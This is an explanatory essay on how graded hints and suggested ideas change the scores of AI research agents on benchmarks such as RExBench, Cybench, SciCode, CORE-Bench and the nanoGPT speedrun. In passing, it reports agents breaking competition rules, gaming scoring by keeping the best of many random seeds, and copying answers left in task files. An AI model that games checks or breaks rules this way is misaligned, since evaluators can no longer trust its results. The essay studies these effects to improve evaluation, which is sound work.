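*RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on new experiments that extend 12 published papers, most of them on language models. One paper tested whether a model can learn an invented word from a definition in its prompt. In the extension, the agent must replace the invented words with existing English ones, sampled by how common they are, to find out whether a word's familiar meaning interferes with learning the new one.

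For each extension, an expert in the field wrote a working solution and then the instructions. The agent receives the instructions, the paper and its code, and has to edit the code. The evaluators then run the edited code on a machine with the same specifications as the expert's. The agent succeeds if its results match the expert's or, where results vary from run to run, fall within two standard deviations of the expert's average. The solutions are not online, so a model cannot have memorised them, whereas the speedrun scripts have always been public.

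Edwards and colleagues offered two levels of hints. Location hints name the function to edit, point to the README file for a setting, or give an identification number buried in the materials. Step-by-step hints break the expert's solution into concrete steps, and agents that got them also got the location hints. Even without hints, the agents had a good deal of help. The instructions for the word-learning task specify the model, the word lists, the software for inflecting the words and the names of the output files. The researchers acknowledge that a PhD student whose adviser suggests an idea gets much less help.

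They ran seven models in two scaffolds. OpenHands lets the model search files, run simple commands and work over many turns. The other scaffold, aider, makes it pick the files and write all its edits in two turns. Neither allowed the agent to run Python, so no agent could test its work. These are the success rates in OpenHands, in percent:

| Model | No hints | Location hints | Step-by-step hints |
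|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 62 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 43 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 37 | 43 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27 | 40 | 35 |
| o4-mini | 8 | 22 | 13 |
| o1 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The paper's headline results are a 33% success rate for the best agent without hints and below 44% with them. Opus 4.5, which the researchers added later, exceeded both figures. Location hints helped every model in this scaffold except R1. Step-by-step hints include everything in the location hints and much more, but for five of the seven models they brought no further improvement or lowered the success rate. Edwards and colleagues had expected them to yield substantially higher success rates.

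Each percentage comes from 60 runs, five on each task, so small differences mean little. Some changes on single tasks, however, are too large to be luck. One task was to repeat an existing experiment on a model that accepts images as well as text. Opus 4.5 in OpenHands succeeded in all five runs with location hints and in none with step-by-step hints, although its code ran without errors every time. This task accounts for 8 of the 12 points that Opus 4.5 lost overall. Across both scaffolds, eight of the 14 agents did worse on this task with step-by-step hints than with location hints, and none did better. The steps probably misled agents, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands followed them and succeeded every time.

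On another task, measuring how complicated pieces of code are, all seven models failed every run in aider, both with no hints and with location hints. With step-by-step hints, six of them succeeded at least once, and Opus 4.5 succeeded every time. An average over 12 tasks combines gains like this with losses like the previous one, so the overall effect can look small.

Opus 4.5 also fell from 23% to 13% in aider when given location hints. The drop may have little to do with the content of the hints. The model edited far fewer of the files that the expert had changed, and it submitted no edits in 17 of its 180 aider runs.

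### Why more help can hurt

Zhao and colleagues think R1 did worse with single hints because it tried to carry them out. Without a hint, it often left the script almost unchanged, which scores zero. With a hint, it attempted a complex change and often introduced bugs that brought the score below zero. If they are right, a lower score can accompany a more ambitious attempt, and the hint exposes a weakness in programming that doesn't show when an agent changes little.

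They also suggest that o3-mini handles long instructions poorly, since adding prose to the pseudocode lowered its score. This explanation is weaker, because the hints fit easily in these models' context windows and R1, the weaker model overall, benefited from all three. The prose might instead have distracted o3-mini from the more exact pseudocode. Padding the pseudocode with irrelevant text of the same length would distinguish the two explanations, much as the generic advice did in the proof-writing test, but neither benchmark included this control.

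A hint can also make an agent fail at a task it can solve alone. On a RExBench task about a model that plays the board game Othello, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands succeeded every time with no hints or with location hints, but failed every time with step-by-step hints. The steps recommended an existing helper function, which the model could not use correctly. With less detailed hints or none, it wrote the same logic itself. The pattern was the same in aider, where it succeeded 60% of the time at each of the two lower hint levels and never with the steps. The hint was sound, since Claude Sonnet 4 used it in OpenHands and succeeded in all five runs. Step-by-step hints also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a different task, about learning unnatural versions of English, where they raised its success rate from 0% to 100%.

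Agents with detailed hints may also investigate less. In OpenHands, Opus 4.5 averaged 88 turns per task without hints and 69 with step-by-step hints, and it processed 31% less text. That makes the run cheaper, but an agent that reads less of the code is less likely to notice that a step does not fit. Edwards and colleagues don't test this explanation, and it can account for only some of the losses, because GPT-5 read slightly more with the steps than without.

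In RExBench, hints helped least for agents that scored zero without them, which Edwards and colleagues take as a sign that using a hint requires some basic competence. Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to see. Their code usually runs but gives the wrong numbers, often because they made changes nobody had asked for. Step-by-step hints don't prevent these changes, which the instructions had already told the agents not to make.

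### The speedrun with 2026 models

Most of the models in these two studies are long out of date. The 2026 studies of the speedrun drop the three hints and start agents from a more recent record, so they show how far agents get without a description of the next improvement.

METR's classification of 77 records helps explain what the original hints gave away. Together, the records made training 31 times faster. Applying existing techniques directly contributed a factor of 6.7, adapting existing work 3.0, and inventing new ideas 1.6. Of the first 20 records, which make up nearly all of Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, only one was an invention, the optimizer Muon. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts the model's weights during training. People mostly contributed by spotting a known technique that would work here and then getting it to work. With a hint, the agent knows which technique to use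 but still has to implement it.

By March 2026, four of the competition's records credited an AI system alongside a person. The third system, described in *Aster* (2026), cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by refining low-level GPU code. Another found that compiled code had been ignoring one of the script's settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR classed all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but they look much like recent human ones. Nobody outside the teams knows how much people steered the AI systems.

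To measure how agents do alone, METR (2026) started six runs from the 78th record, at 85.56 seconds. Two people who have contributed many records estimated that a further 1% speedup would take a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. METR found the budget at which an agent stops being better value than a person, which it calls the expenditure horizon. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains disappeared when METR measured their final scripts again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made the script faster, but the highest horizon was about $3,000, which is the human cost of a speedup of around 1.2%.

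In *NanoGPT-Bench*, published in May 2026, the company Intology found that coding agents recovered 9.3% of human progress, mostly by adjusting settings. The agents considered new algorithms but tended not to implement them.

Results on another track of the competition are much better. Entrants there may change only the optimizer and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss, so hardware speed doesn't matter. The AI company Prime Intellect ran Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on this track for two weeks and reported the results in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990.

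These agents had no written hints, but they could read the proposals that human contestants were posting at the time. Opus found one of its main ingredients, a variant of Muon, only because it had stopped working and fetched the latest proposals when the researchers restarted it. When the researchers required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline. The researchers also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to correct an agent that had broken the rules or become stuck on one method.

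The company then removed the outside information. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August, covers 153 runs by 18 models with no internet access. The agents received a tuned script that needs 3,290 steps, the rules, and the knowledge that a better method exists. The best human claim stood at 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 got to 2,726 after almost nine days:

> (3,290 − 2,726) ÷ (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 ÷ 690 ≈ 82%

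This is calculated in the same way as the fraction of speedup recovered, but with steps instead of seconds. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% of the gap, Kimi K3 52% and GPT-5.5 only 8%. Fable had closed 41% after its first 24 hours.

Some of the rise from the 20% ceiling of 2025 to an unhinted 82% is real progress, but the two figures measure different things. Zhao and colleagues averaged three runs on each of 19 tasks. Prime Intellect mostly started at least three runs per model, continued the most promising one and reported its best result. Two runs by the same model in the same scaffold typically ended 54 steps apart after a day, which is 8% of the whole gap. The newer models may also have been trained on more of the published optimizer research. Their winning ingredients all resembled methods already in the literature, and no run produced a fundamentally new one.

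The scaffold seems to matter less than run-to-run variation. *Prime Agent (2026)* compares Prime Intellect's scaffold with alternatives for three models and finds little effect on final records relative to this variation. Kimi K3 did better in Prime Agent than in its developer's scaffold, but by 44 steps, which is within the normal difference between two runs of the same setup.

Comparing the May and August results gives a rough idea of how much access to other people's methods helps. GPT-5.5 reached 2,950 steps in May, when it could read them, and 3,234 in August, when it could not. Opus 4.8 reached 3,018 without them, behind the older Opus 4.7 with them. However, the May agents also had two weeks, human supervision and notes from each other's work, while GPT-5.5's best run in August lasted about a day, so the gap can't be attributed to access to methods alone.

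Access to papers may also narrow the range of ideas agents try. Prime Intellect tried a few runs with a tool for finding papers and judged that the models were slightly more creative without it, though it gives no figures. In earlier experiments, the researchers had suspected that agents focused too much on existing proposals.

The August rulebook contained one error, a slightly high estimate of how much results vary from one training run to the next. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself instead of relying on the estimate, and those runs cluster near the top of the results. Checking did not necessarily cause the better scores, because stronger models may be more inclined to check what they read.

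## What does a score with graded help tell us that a single score does not?

An agent that scores 20% without help may lack good ideas, or it may have good ideas but write code that breaks. Graded help can separate these cases because the task stays fixed while the help changes. If the score jumps when one kind of help is added, the agent probably needed that kind of help.

Some tests use different tasks at each level. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) sorts 82 research tasks into four levels, from following an established workflow to solving open-ended problems. If an agent does worse on the open-ended problems, it could be because it has less guidance or because those problems are harder.

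### Ways to vary the help

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 tasks from hacking competitions, in which contestants find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a secret string called the flag. In unguided mode, the agent has to find the flag alone. In guided mode, it works through the task as a series of questions, the last of which asks for the flag.

One task involves a login page that requires one-time passwords. The questions ask which file holds the account credentials, which file contains the weakness, which operator in that file is at fault, what type of value gets past it, and what the flag is. In one run, GPT-4o missed the second question and got the other four right, so it earned 4/5 for the questions and full marks for the flag. These are the averages for four of the eight models, in percent:

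| Model | Flag, unguided | Flag, guided | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5 | 15.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 17.5 | 28.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0 | 12.5 | 36.8 |
| o1-preview | 10.0 | 10.0 | 46.8 |

One task is worth 2.5 points in the first two columns, so with guidance GPT-4o captured two more flags and Claude 3.5 Sonnet captured one fewer. Guided agents also had more steps. They had five per question, which makes 25 on the login task, while unguided agents had 15 per task. Some of GPT-4o's gain may come from the extra steps.

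Evaluators still use Cybench, but sometimes without its questions. *Beyond Success Rate*, a July 2026 study of security agents, ran 39 of the challenges and scored only the final flag.

Scientific background is another kind of help. *SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) turns scientists' research code into 80 programming problems, each made up of smaller steps. The model can attempt a problem with or without scientific background written by an expert, and can build on either its own earlier steps, right or wrong, or correct ones. In the standard setting, it gets no background and builds on its own steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 3 of the 65 test problems that way and 8 with the background. Tian and colleagues see the run without background as a test of scientific knowledge and reasoning as well as coding, and the run with it as mainly a test of coding and following instructions.

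Scores on SciCode later stalled, and faults in the test were a large part of the reason. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, found 263 defects, 192 of which caused the scorer to reject correct solutions. After they fixed the test, twelve recent models solved 69 to 92% of the problems with the background, up from 9 to 27%. Removing the background still lowered scores a great deal. These are the percentages of problems that three of the models solved completely:

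| Model | With background | Without background |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.6 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.5 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1 | 57.8 |

Gemini solved six more problems than Opus with the background and four fewer without it. These are single runs, so the order could change on a repeat, but readers would have missed this reversal if the evaluator had published only one column.

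In *ScienceAgentBench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) offer shorter hints. Their agents write programs for 102 data analysis tasks from published papers, such as predicting whether a drug is toxic. Experts supplied up to three pieces of knowledge per task, each an explanation of a term, a formula or an example of how to use a software tool. The best agent apart from those using o1-preview solved 32.4% of the tasks without this knowledge and 34.3% with it, a difference of two tasks. o1-preview went from 42.2% to 41.2%. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (April 2026), an audit, lists 12 author-confirmed defects in the benchmark, and a few faulty tasks could hide or create a difference of two.

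In *CORE-Bench*, by Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), the task is to run the code behind a published paper and answer questions about the output, such as how accurate a model was. The three levels differ in how much of this work is already done. At the Easy level, the agent gets the output of a successful run and only has to find the answers. At the Medium level, it gets a file that sets up the right software, plus instructions for using it. At the Hard level, it has only the README, so it must install the software and work out the command itself.

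The best agent, which used GPT-4o, scored 60% on Easy, 58% on Medium and 21% on Hard. It had little trouble running code that someone else had prepared, but a lot of trouble setting up the software. Most of its failures on Easy involved figures. It answered 88% of the text questions correctly and 59% of those that required reading an image.

Easier levels can help explain why an agent fails at the hardest level, but not once it solves every task there. Kapoor and colleagues ran only the Hard level of CORE-Bench on their Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In December 2025 the organisers announced on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard that the benchmark was solved, after the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then corrected the test in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, and the best agent still scored 100%.

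Evaluators can also measure the effect of help but keep it out of the headline score. The tasks in *SWE-bench* (2023) are faults that users reported in real software projects. In the main results, a search program picked the files that the model saw. In another experiment, the model saw exactly the files that the human programmer had changed to fix the fault, and scores went up. This help isn't possible for a new fault, because nobody knows yet which files the fix will change, but it separates finding the right place in the code from repairing it.

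### An invented profile of three agents

Suppose evaluators run three agents on 20 tasks like the invented one of improving a small model at school mathematics. They use four levels of help, each of which includes everything in the levels below it:

- **None:** the bare task description.
- **Method:** the sentence suggesting step-by-step solutions from a stronger model.
- **Plan:** a list of what to do, which is to generate the solutions, remove the wrong ones, train on the rest and check the answer format.
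- **Code:** a working script that generates and filters the solutions.

The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent solves:

| Agent | None | Method | Plan | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 65 | 70 | 75 |
| B | 20 | 25 | 30 | 80 |
| C | 40 | 45 | 70 | 75 |

A and B have equal unassisted scores. A's score more than triples when it is told which method to use, so it can plan and carry out the work but seldom thinks of the right approach. B gains almost nothing from the method or the plan but reaches 80% with the script, which suggests that it cannot write the code. A researcher with plenty of ideas would benefit a lot from A and very little from B. C probably often finds the method by itself, since being told it adds only one task, but it has trouble turning the method into a sequence of steps. Differences of 5 points in the table are single tasks and mean nothing on their own.

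The least help an agent needs can itself serve as a score. If T is the success rate that the evaluators require, then

> least help needed = the lowest level at which the agent's score is at least T

With the threshold T at 60%, A needs to be given the method, C the plan and B the code. C solves twice as many tasks as A without help, yet needs more help than A to reach 60%. With T at 40%, C needs no help, but A still needs the method. The score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluators state the threshold, which they should ideally choose before seeing the results.

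Evaluators can also record the least help an agent needs to solve each task. Agent A solves four tasks alone, nine more with the method, one more with the plan and one more with the code, and never solves the other five. This assumes that extra help never makes A fail a task it can solve with less. The per-task record keeps more information than a single help level, and it doesn't depend on a threshold.

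Graded help can also show progress that the unassisted score misses. If a new version of B still solved 20% of the tasks alone but now solved 70% with a plan, its programming would have improved enormously. Evaluators who want early warning of research ability would want to know that. Partial scores can look too encouraging, though. In 2024 Llama 3 70B completed 14.6% of the steps in SciCode without solving a single whole problem. Errors add up along a chain of steps. If an agent gets each step right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a five-step task only about a third of the time:

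> 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

### Why a hint helped

A jump in the score shows which help worked, but help sometimes works for a different reason than its label suggests. Hu and colleagues examined 31 steps in SciCode that at least two of three strong models failed without background text and passed with it. In some cases the background supplied missing knowledge, as intended. In a problem about light scattering, for example, the models without the background used the wrong value for the momentum a photon transfers.

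In another problem, the task description stated an unusual version of an equation, but all three models replaced it with the textbook version. They used the unusual version only when the background repeated it at the point where they had to write the code. In a third case, the models had the right method but made bookkeeping errors, such as halving a number twice, and the background served as a check. An evaluator who saw only the scores would have attributed all of these failures to a lack of scientific knowledge.

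Evaluators can investigate what caused a jump in score by reading the logs of the runs on both sides of it, as Hu and colleagues did, or by adding a control. For example, a control that repeats the task description in different words would show how much of the gain comes from reminding the agent of the task.

### Adding help until the agent succeeds

All these benchmarks fix the help in advance. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI system stands by to help. They want to measure autonomy, which they define as how far an agent is designed to work without its user, and they describe five roles for that user:

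| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off |
| 4 | Approver | Gives permission and removes obstacles, such as a missing password |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction when the agent asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work |
| 1 | Operator | Makes the plan and calls on the agent for support |

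The evaluators choose a threshold T and run the agent on the tasks with no help. If it reaches T, it is a level 5 agent. If it doesn't, they run the tasks again with a user who may act as an approver, then as a consultant, and so on until the agent reaches T. The user logs every intervention, and the evaluators use the log to assign a level. Five rounds are expensive, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluators expect, then trying less help if the agent succeeds and more if it fails.

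A person can respond to whatever has gone wrong, unlike a hint written months earlier, but then the help is no longer the same for every agent. An experienced consultant will get an agent further than a novice will, so the agent's level depends partly on who helped it. Feng and colleagues also measure the help an agent asks for, so a capable agent that its developers designed to check in often may get a low level. That is reasonable for a measure of autonomy but misleading for a measure of research skill.

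Repeating the test until the agent passes also makes it more likely to pass by chance. If the threshold T is 60% of 20 tasks, an agent that solves half of its tasks on average, whatever help it gets, has a 25% chance of reaching T in any one round and a 77% chance of reaching it at least once in five. If it did, the evaluators would wrongly attribute the success to the help given in that round. Running every level several times would make this error less likely, but it would cost several times as much.

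The essay reports no trial of the procedure. The closest is an experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, in which five people with data science degrees tried to reproduce results from 20 published papers. In 25 sessions they worked with GPT-5.4 in Codex, which had instructions to ask for help if it was still stuck after two or three attempts. In 19 of these sessions the agent did everything alone once started. In the other six, the help ranged from small suggestions to a complete change of direction. The helpers were co-authors of the study, and there were no verified answers to check the results against, so the 19 sessions show how seldom the agent needed help but not how often it was right.

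### When the levels mislead

The least help an agent needs is a meaningful measure only if more help never hurts. If an agent succeeds with the method, fails with the plan and succeeds again with the code, there is no single level at which it starts to succeed. Evaluators who start with no help and add more would report the method as the least help needed, while those who start with the code and remove help would report the code. Extra help often lowered scores in the speedrun and in RExBench. In CORE-Bench, an agent built on AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold, solved 17 of 45 tasks at the Medium level and 16 at Easy. That difference is probably chance, but the agent also had a specific problem at Medium, where it sometimes read the README and tried to install everything by hand instead of using the file it had been given. Evaluators can see such reversals if they score every level, but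 not if they stop at the first success.

The levels should also differ only in how much help they give. Siegel and colleagues wrote separate advice for their own agent at each level of CORE-Bench. At the Hard level, for example, they told it to work out which software it needed before running anything. The agent had the least material but the most advice at that level, so its score there might have been even lower without the advice.

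Uneven hints distort comparisons between tasks. Nine experts from four disciplines wrote the hints in ScienceAgentBench, and some will have written more useful hints than others. If hints help more in chemistry than in geography, the agents may know less chemistry, or the chemists may write better hints. Comparisons between agents on the same tasks are safer, since every agent reads the same text, but a hint can still suit one agent better than another. Many of the hints named specialised tools that the agents didn't know well. Agents given the hints used those tools and made mistakes, and in 14 of the 17 combinations of model and scaffold, fewer programs ran without errors than when the agents had no hints. A similar problem affects scores for partial progress. In the Cybench login task, naming the file with the credentials counts as much as getting the flag.

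Hint writers who know how the scorer works can reveal more than they intend. Chen and colleagues showed their experts the reference program and the grading rubric before asking for hints. The hints raised the success rate in 10 of the 17 combinations and lowered it in the other 7, but in all 17 the agents' programs became more similar to the reference program. This is what one would expect if the hints describe the reference solution, which may be only one of several good ones. In SciCode, Hu and colleagues found 77 cases in which the scorer required a choice that the task description had left open, such as the sign of the last column in a matrix calculation where either sign was valid. A hint writer who had seen the answer could include the required sign without noticing, and the score would rise even though the agent had not become better at mathematics.

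A later question can also reveal the answer to an earlier one. In the Cybench login task, the second question asks which file contains the weakness, and the third names that file. GPT-4o got the second question wrong and every later one right. Its score of four out of five therefore includes some help that the scoring rule does not count.

Memorised solutions undermine the diagnosis. An agent that remembers the answer needs no help, so it seems to have every skill. An agent that half remembers it may need only the name of the method to recall the rest, which makes it look like agent A in the invented table, short of ideas but good at carrying them out. Zhang and colleagues chose recent competitions to reduce this problem, and nearly all the successful runs were on tasks that had appeared after the models' training data ended. Those competitions no longer protect against memorisation, because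 they date from 2022 to 2024 and the organisers published detailed solutions.

An answer already on the agent's computer causes a similar problem. Nadgir and colleagues found shortcuts in 20 of the tasks at CORE-Bench's Hard level. Among other things, they searched the logs for agents reading answers from results left in the files. An agent that does this is doing the Easy version of the task, but its result is scored as Hard.

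Chen and colleagues took precautions against both problems. They deleted five data points from each test set wherever possible, so that a program that loads the original public data gives the wrong output. For tasks that involve training a model, they also replaced the test answers with dummy values. These measures catch an agent that recites a program or copies the answers, but not one that remembers which method worked and writes new code for it. That agent's unassisted score would still make it look good at choosing methods.

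## Can a suggested approach stand in for research taste?

Research taste is skill at judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are in. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides it into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. A benchmark normally picks the problem, leaving the agent to choose what to try and when to give up on it. In the invented ten-hour task, the sentence "Consider training the model on step-by-step solutions written by a stronger model" removes most of that choice too, so the score no longer shows whether the agent would have picked that method over the alternatives.

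### Twenty approaches and six trials

The value of a suggestion depends on how hard the search would have been without it. Suppose the task has 20 plausible approaches, exactly one of them works, and the agent has time to try six in its ten hours. If it picks six at random, the working one is among them 6/20 of the time, or 30%. A sentence naming the approach raises this to 100%. The agent must also implement the approach correctly, which it does with probability q:

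> success without the suggestion = 0.3 × q
>
> success with the suggestion = 1 × q
>
> gain = 0.7 × q

An agent that programs well, with q at 90%, goes from 27% to 90%. One with q at 20% goes from 6% to 20%.

Agents don't pick at random, of course. Suppose an agent can rule out some of the bad approaches just by thinking about them, then tries six of those that remain. If r is the chance that the working approach is among its six trials, the gain is q × (1 − r):

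| Approaches left after thinking | Chance that six trials include the working one (r) | Gain if q is 90% | Gain if q is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 63 points | 14 points |
| 15 | 40% | 54 points | 12 points |
| 12 | 50% | 45 points | 10 points |
| 10 | 60% | 36 points | 8 points |
| 6 | 100% | 0 points | 0 points |

The suggestion helps less as the agent's own judgement improves, and it doesn't help at all if the agent can cut the list to six. Extra trials have the same effect as better judgement. Twelve random picks from the full list have a 60% chance of including the working approach, the same as six picks from a list of ten.

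A small gain is therefore ambiguous unless we also know the score with the suggestion. A ten-point gain to 20% would mean that the agent programs badly and would have found the approach half the time on its own. A ten-point gain to 90% would mean that it programs very well and would have found the approach almost nine times in ten.

The model leaves out two things that can make a suggestion worth more. First, an agent may rank approaches worse than chance. The agents in PostTrainBench nearly always chose supervised fine-tuning, so they would rarely have reached the working approach if it had been something else. Second, an agent that knows the right approach can use its other five trials to fix a failed attempt. If the attempts were independent, an agent with q at 20% would succeed at least once in six tries 74% of the time. But the agent will tend to repeat its mistakes, so the true figure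 is lower.

### Good ideas that agents could not use

In *MLRC-Bench*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) varied the source of the idea and kept the agent the same. The benchmark has seven competitions from machine learning conferences, each with starter code. A score of 0 matches the organisers' baseline and 100 matches the best human entry. GPT-4o attempted every task with no idea supplied, with an idea taken from top entries or leading papers, and with an idea written by a separate agent running OpenAI's o1. The researchers report the best of its eight attempts in each condition.

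| Task | No idea | Human idea | Idea from o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting rainfall from satellite data | 47.5 | 12.3 | 39.4 |
| Finding the trigger that makes a sabotaged model misbehave | 10.4 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Making a model forget chosen training data | −18.0 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Average of all seven tasks | 5.4 | 3.5 | 7.1 |

On the other four tasks, GPT-4o scored between −4.9 and 2.2 whatever it was given.

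The rainfall task dominates the averages and makes ideas from winning humans appear harmful. Without it, the averages are −1.6 with no idea, 2.1 with a human idea and 1.7 with one from o1, so the order reverses. Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o did well on rainfall because solutions to similar problems are easy to find online. That means r, as defined above, was already high on that task, so the human idea had little to add and may have drawn the agent away from an approach it knew how to build.

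The same study also measured how often an attempt succeeded, meaning that it closed at least 5% of the gap to the best human entry. Good ideas raised the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed, and human ideas appeared to help more than those from o1. This fits the table, where GPT-4o passed the 5% mark on three tasks with human ideas and on two without. Human ideas seem to have made small gains more likely without producing large ones.

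The bottleneck was probably implementation. The best agent in the study, which ran a Gemini model, fixed only 17.2% of the errors it met when running its code. Such an agent has a low q, so the formula predicts a small gain from even a perfect suggestion. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones program far better, so the result is weak evidence of how much a good idea would help them.

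If implementation is the problem, evaluators can supply know-how instead of an idea. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built *AutoTrainess*, the scaffold that raised GPT-5.4's score on PostTrainBench, to do this by writing the habits of experienced engineers into workflows and rules. Before choosing a data format, the agent must inspect how the benchmark actually presents its questions. It must do a small trial run before a big one, and may use only one training program. After each evaluation, it reads 15 randomly chosen answers and decides whether the main failures come from the data, the training or the answer format. It then logs what it did and sets a target for the next round.

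| Agent | Plain scaffold | With AutoTrainess | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.13 | 19.58 | 7.45 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.71 | 23.35 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.21 | 26.94 | 3.73 |

DeepSeek, the weaker model, gained about twice as much as GPT-5.4, as expected if the rules supply skills that GPT-5.4 already partly had. But the size of GPT-5.4's gain is uncertain. Rank and colleagues measured only 20.2 for GPT-5.4 in plain Codex, which would make the gain 6.7 points, and two runs of the same agent often differ by 3 or 4 points. DeepSeek's larger gain is harder to attribute to chance.

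Some of the rules do suggest an approach. They require the agent to adjust all of the model's weights in supervised fine-tuning, and they allow reinforcement learning only if recent results support it. But most of the help seems to have come from the rules about procedure. When Yu and colleagues removed one part at a time, on the seven tasks that use Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.4's score fell from 32.6 to 20.2 without the training rules, to 24.0 without the evaluation rules, and only to 29.1 without the data rules, which guide the choice of what to train on. The plain agent, with no rules at all, scored 26.7, which is higher than the agent scored when only the training, evaluation or logging rules were removed. With seven tasks per version, these scores are noisy, and only the largest drop is likely to mean much.

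The researchers also counted how often the agent tested a newly trained model and how often the test led to a lasting improvement. With all the rules, GPT-5.4 ran 111 tests and kept 7 improvements, a rate of 6.3%. The plain agent ran 86 and kept 5, or 5.8%. These numbers are small, but the rules seem to have helped the agent search faster rather than given it research taste, since it ran more tests with a success rate that was barely higher.

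### Directions that keep agents apart

A suggestion can also point to a broad area and leave the method open. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) tested this on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small, weak model has to teach a stronger one. Each teaching method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked in parallel and shared their findings and code.

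In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), each agent began from a different, deliberately vague direction. One was advised to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings, and another to consider giving some training examples more weight. The agents came up with the specific methods themselves. In five days, at a cost of about $18,000, they reached a score of 0.97. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23.

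A second team of nine agents with no assigned directions progressed more slowly and finished lower, though still at almost three times the human result. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training or data filtering, and tracked how evenly the agents spread across them. The agents without directions soon concentrated on a few families, mainly self-training, while those with directions stayed spread out.

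The arithmetic of 20 approaches shows why vague directions could matter so much. If nine agents with six trials each all try the same six approaches, the team finds the working one 30% of the time, no more often than a single agent. If each picks its six independently at random, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

> 1 − 0.7⁹ ≈ 96%

Whoever assigns the directions doesn't need to know which approach works, as long as the agents don't all choose the same one. Wen and colleagues write that if taste means only picking directions that end up with good results, it is debatable "whether we need taste or just diversity". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took a different view in the newsletter Import AI (2026), writing that proposing directions was the only meaningful role a human played in the research. But the team without directions also got a strong result, which suggests that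 even this role was helpful rather than necessary.

During development, Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents that worked from the pool made much less progress than those with vague directions. The researchers did not test this at full scale. Many of the ideas again belonged to a few families. Others sounded principled but failed, and agents committed to them wasted time they could have saved by changing course after the first bad result. In MLRC-Bench, too, o1's ratings of how innovative a solution was had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how well it worked.

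Each condition had only one team, so some of the difference between conditions may be luck. The agents could submit as many solutions as they liked for scoring, and some exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping the best. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was within the noise.

A larger follow-up used real experts' ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents train faults such as deception and flattery out of small models. They recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research and a published paper on one of the faults, and paid them to spend up to eight hours on each idea for a training method. These experts produced 30 ideas covering seven faults.

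Each of 30 runs then began from one of these ideas. The agent was instructed to implement it faithfully, improve on it, and abandon it only if something else clearly worked better after a fair try. In another 30 runs on the same faults, the agent chose its own direction. The two groups performed about equally well.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether giving a team several human ideas would help by making its search more varied. On jailbreaks, which trick a model into helping with harmful requests, they ran seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five agents shared one, and seven in which each agent got a different one. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, though the difference was within the margin of error. Different ideas made the early search more varied, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods, and all the teams ended up working mostly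 within one family of methods.

This seems to contradict the April result, where directions helped. The April directions were vague and were tested with one team per condition, while the later ones were complete proposals tested with many more runs. The problems and the Claude model also differed. Perhaps most importantly, every team in the later study, with or without a human idea, first received a survey of published methods written by four other agents. That survey had probably already ruled out much of the list. In a single test on flattery, removing the survey cut the share of the fault that the agents fixed from 29.4% to 20.7%. Chen and colleagues point out that their comparison therefore tests whether a human needs to choose among the ideas in the human literature, not whether those ideas help, because both groups had read them.

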